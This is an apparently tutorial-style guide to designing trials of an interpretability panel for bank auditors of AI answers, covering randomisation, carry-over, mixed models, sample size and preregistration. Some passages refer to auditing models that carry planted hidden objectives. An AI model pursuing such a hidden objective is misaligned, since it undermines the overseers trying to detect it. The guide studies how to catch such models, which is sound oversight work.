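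In counterfactual simulation, people who saw heatmaps gave worse descriptions than people who didn't. Five of the six people without heatmaps noticed that blurring didn't change the output when the classifier had found no train or bus. Only four of the 12 with ideal heatmaps and three of the 24 with ordinary ones noticed this. The heatmaps may have distracted people from a simple pattern.

The bank could make an ideal panel by asking the people who planted the objective to choose the most revealing features and label them accurately. If auditors still missed the objective, better software for finding features probably wouldn't help much, and the bank should work on the format or on training its auditors.

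### Assigning people or cases at random

The bank can randomize by auditor, so that each auditor always has the panel or never does. Or it can randomize by case, so that every auditor examines some answers with the panel and others without it.

If the bank assigns each auditor to work either with the panel or without it, nothing she learns from the panel can affect work done without it. But the two groups may differ by chance. Even with 61 participants in Lincroft and colleagues' study, those who got Transformer Explainer were noticeably more interested in learning about AI than the others. With six auditors, a single exceptionally good one could decide the result. A bank with so few auditors has to assign cases instead of people, as Amarasinghe and colleagues did with three fraud analysts.

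*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial of this kind by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The trial involved 16 developers and 246 tasks, according to *IACDM* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted programming. The developers listed work they wanted to do anyway and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After they had made their forecasts, a simulated coin flip determined, for nearly every task, whether they could use AI on it.

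Assigning cases to conditions at random doesn't remove bad luck either, because most of the harder tasks may land in one condition. *Counting the Bandages* reanalyses the METR data and finds that AI slowed the developers by 19% or 24%, depending on the averaging method, but by 34% without adjusting for a chance imbalance. No developer did the same task both with and without AI, so it's also impossible to tell from the data which tasks AI helped with, and the share of tasks it helped with could be anywhere from 3% to 82%.

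Another disadvantage of assigning cases is that using the panel on one answer may change how an auditor reads the next one without it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of decision aids dealt with changes in people's behaviour over time. They split an aid's total effect into an immediate effect, which occurs on first use, and a habituation effect, which comes from having used the aid before. They also define a skilling effect, the change in people's unaided work after using the aid.

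Suppose an AI adviser is right about 90% of yes-or-no decisions, and people who always have its advice gradually become 20 percentage points more likely to follow it. In a trial that gives them advice on only half the cases, they become 10 points more likely to follow it. Following the advice is right 90% of the time and going against it is right 10% of the time, so the missing 10 points would have raised accuracy by 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8 points. In the long run, the trial therefore underestimates the benefit of always having the advice by 8 points. If people instead learn to ignore good advice, the trial overestimates the benefit.

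Wang and Baiocchi's solution is to give some people the aid throughout, others never, and have the rest start or stop using it at different times. But when they simulated growing reliance on advice, this design needed more than about 175 people to have a smaller overall error than assigning cases if past use had a strong influence, and more than about 3,700 if it had a weak one.

With six auditors, the bank should therefore probably assign answers and check for carry-over afterwards. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes such a check on a judge who decided 1,891 cases and saw a risk score for the defendant in some of them. It found no significant evidence that giving the judge scores in earlier cases affected later decisions. But according to Wang and Baiocchi, the researchers acknowledged that the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

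The order of the conditions can also affect performance. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants judged every case without AI and then judged the same cases again with it. This gives each person a baseline, but any improvement may come partly from seeing the cases a second time. The study randomised which type of explanation people saw first, though, so order shouldn't favour either type.

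*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used a better order for comparing aided and unaided work. Clinicians judged four cases and had AI advice on all but one, chosen at random, so practice couldn't consistently favour the cases with advice. Advice on earlier cases could still influence the unaided one. The bank could copy this order by randomly mixing answers with and without the panel and never repeating an answer.

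### Treating both people and cases as samples

The bank wants a result that also applies to auditors and answers outside its study. Suppose 200 volunteers judge the same ten answers, and the panel's benefit varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The choice of answers alone then gives the average benefit a standard error of 15/√10, or 4.7 points. A panel that helps by 5 points on average could easily appear useless. Recruiting 2,000 volunteers wouldn't reduce this standard error, as *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) points out. Using 100 answers would reduce it to 1.5 points.

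Researchers make the opposite mistake when they treat many decisions by a few people as if each came from a different person. In Im and colleagues' study, six people each answered 15 questions, giving 90 answers in total. The published margins of error match those for 90 independent answers. But a person who is good at the task tends to do well on all 15 questions, so the true margins are probably wider.

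A mixed-effects model takes both kinds of variation into account. For the bank's study, a simple version is

log[*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)] = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × panel + *u* + *v*,

where *P* is the probability of a correct decision and "panel" is 1 if the auditor has the panel and 0 if not. The term *u* is higher for better auditors, and *v* is higher for easier answers. The software treats both as random draws from normal distributions and estimates how widely each varies. The panel's effect is *β*₁, which researchers usually report as an odds ratio, *e* to the power *β*₁. A rise in accuracy from 80 to 85%, for example, takes the odds from 4 to about 5.7, an odds ratio of 1.4.

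This version assumes that the panel changes the log odds by the same amount for every auditor and every answer. To generalise to other answers, researchers also need a term that lets the panel's effect vary across answers. Lincroft and colleagues included terms for people and questions so that their result would apply beyond the 13 questions. But both groups answered the same questions, so hard questions lowered both scores. The result could be limited to these questions if the gap between the tools varies by question, and their model, as they describe it, has no term for that variation. Three of the nine topics made up nearly two thirds of the gap, so other questions might have produced a quite different result.

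Adding more cases protects better than using a more elaborate statistical model. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 693 people judged whether texts came from a human or an AI, with all conditions sharing a pool of 678 texts. The analysis treated both people and texts as random draws. It also let each explanation method's effect differ between AI and human texts, because a pilot had suggested that some explanations pushed people towards answering "human". The bank should likewise let the panel's effect differ between faulty and sound answers, in case the panel simply makes auditors more suspicious of both.

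In Dinu and colleagues' experiment, the examples varied in difficulty more than the workers varied in ability, so additional examples might have been more useful than additional workers. Three or six auditors are too few for any model to estimate well how auditors in general differ, so the bank would have to present its result as a finding about those auditors only.

### How many decisions the bank needs

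Suppose auditors are right 80% of the time without the panel, and the bank wants to detect a rise to 85%. A common rule for the number of decisions in each group is

*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *δ*²,

where *p* is the accuracy and *δ* the difference. It gives an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level. For that, *δ* has to be about 2.8 standard errors, and the squared standard error of a difference between two groups is 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The 16 is roughly 2 × 2.8². Here the rule gives 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05² = 1,024 decisions per group.

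The rule assumes the decisions are independent, but decisions by the same person tend to be alike. If each person makes *m* decisions and the correlation between them is *ρ*, researchers multiply the required number of decisions by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. The table uses *ρ* = 0.05.

| Decisions per person | Design effect | Decisions per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.45 | 1,485 | 149 |
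| 100 | 5.95 | 6,093 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 50.95 | 52,173 | 53 |

If each person makes 100 decisions, the bank needs 61 people in each group, or about 6,100 decisions per group. Asking each person for ten times as many decisions would reduce each group by only eight people, and no number of decisions per person would bring it below 52.

No bank has that many auditors, which is another reason to assign answers, rather than people, to the two conditions. Each auditor then works both with and without the panel, so her general skill largely cancels out. About 1,000 decisions in each condition would be enough, so each of six auditors would make roughly 170 with the panel and 170 without it. This would take each auditor about an hour and a half at 15 seconds a decision, but more than a year at a day a decision.

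These figures are for overall accuracy. Only faulty answers count toward the share of faults that auditors catch, so if half the answers are faulty, the bank needs twice as many decisions to detect the same rise in that share.

### Deciding in advance what counts as a result

Suppose the panel is useless and the bank tests it on accuracy, faults caught, false alarms, time and confidence. If the five measures were independent, the bank would have a 23% chance of finding at least one result significant at the 5% level. Preregistration reduces this risk by having researchers publish their main measure, sample size, analysis and rules for excluding participants before they collect any data.

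Exclusion rules can greatly affect the results of a small study. Lincroft and colleagues excluded six people, four of whom had retaken the screening survey until they qualified. Including those six shrinks the gap between the tools from 1.2 questions to 0.5. The reasons for excluding them look sound, but readers generally can't tell whether the results influenced such choices unless the researchers committed to their exclusion rules beforehand.

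Researchers also need to decide what counts as no effect, because a non-significant result may only mean that the study was small. In an equivalence test, they first decide which differences are too small to matter, such as those under 5 points. They can then claim equivalence if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and 5. If accuracy is about 80% and the panel makes no difference, this takes about 1,100 independent decisions per group, slightly more than detecting a 5-point gain.

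Lincroft and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of at least 2.2 questions, so they claimed neither an advantage nor equivalence. Lukassen and colleagues were less careful in concluding that summaries don't improve accuracy. They treated odds ratios between 0.84 and 1.20 as negligible, and required a 95% probability that the true value was in that range before accepting that there was no meaningful effect. When they compared judges who had the figures and summary with judges who had neither, the probability was only 35%, so a useful improvement remains possible, at least in that comparison.

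Speed and confidence should be measured separately from accuracy, since neither reliably indicates it. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) analysed accuracy, confidence and reaction time separately for 300 participants. People can even think a tool sped them up when it slowed them down. According to *IACDM*, developers in the METR study expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards thought it had made them 20% faster, but they were 19% slower.

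*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) found that people given useful explanations solved puzzles better than people given placebo explanations, but it found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two groups. Lukassen and colleagues found that summaries made their language-model judges more confident. After a placebo test, they attributed this to the presence of text rather than what it said.

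If the panel makes auditors faster but less accurate, the bank has to weigh one against the other. *Counting the Bandages* suggests dividing the time saved per task by the increase in errors per task. For example, if the panel saves two minutes per answer but auditors miss one more fault in every 100 answers, it saves 2 ÷ 0.01 = 200 minutes for each additional missed fault. The panel saves time overall only if a missed fault takes less than 200 minutes to fix, which is unlikely if the fault is a hidden objective.

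### Which designs support which conclusions

Each study in the table is assumed to be large enough and to find a clear difference, except the one in the last row, which has no comparison group.

| Study of the panel | What the bank can conclude | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers compare two features, shown at random as bars or shades of grey | People read one format more accurately | Whether more accurate reading improves audits |
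| Volunteers judge answers with the panel or with no tool | Having the panel improves these judgements | Whether the features helped or people just tried harder |
| The same, with additional groups that see random features or a plain list | Whether the features help, and whether the format adds anything | Whether auditors would benefit too |
| Auditors use the real panel or an ideal one | How much a better choice of features and labels could help | Whether any software can produce such a panel |
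| Six auditors judge hundreds of answers, each randomly with or without the panel | The panel helps these six with answers like these | Whether it helps other auditors, or still helps after months of use |
| Auditors examine many models, some with planted objectives, each randomly with or without the panel | The panel helps them find planted objectives | Whether it helps with objectives that nobody planted |
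| One team uses the panel for three months, with no comparison group | How auditors use it and what problems they meet | Whether it improves their decisions |
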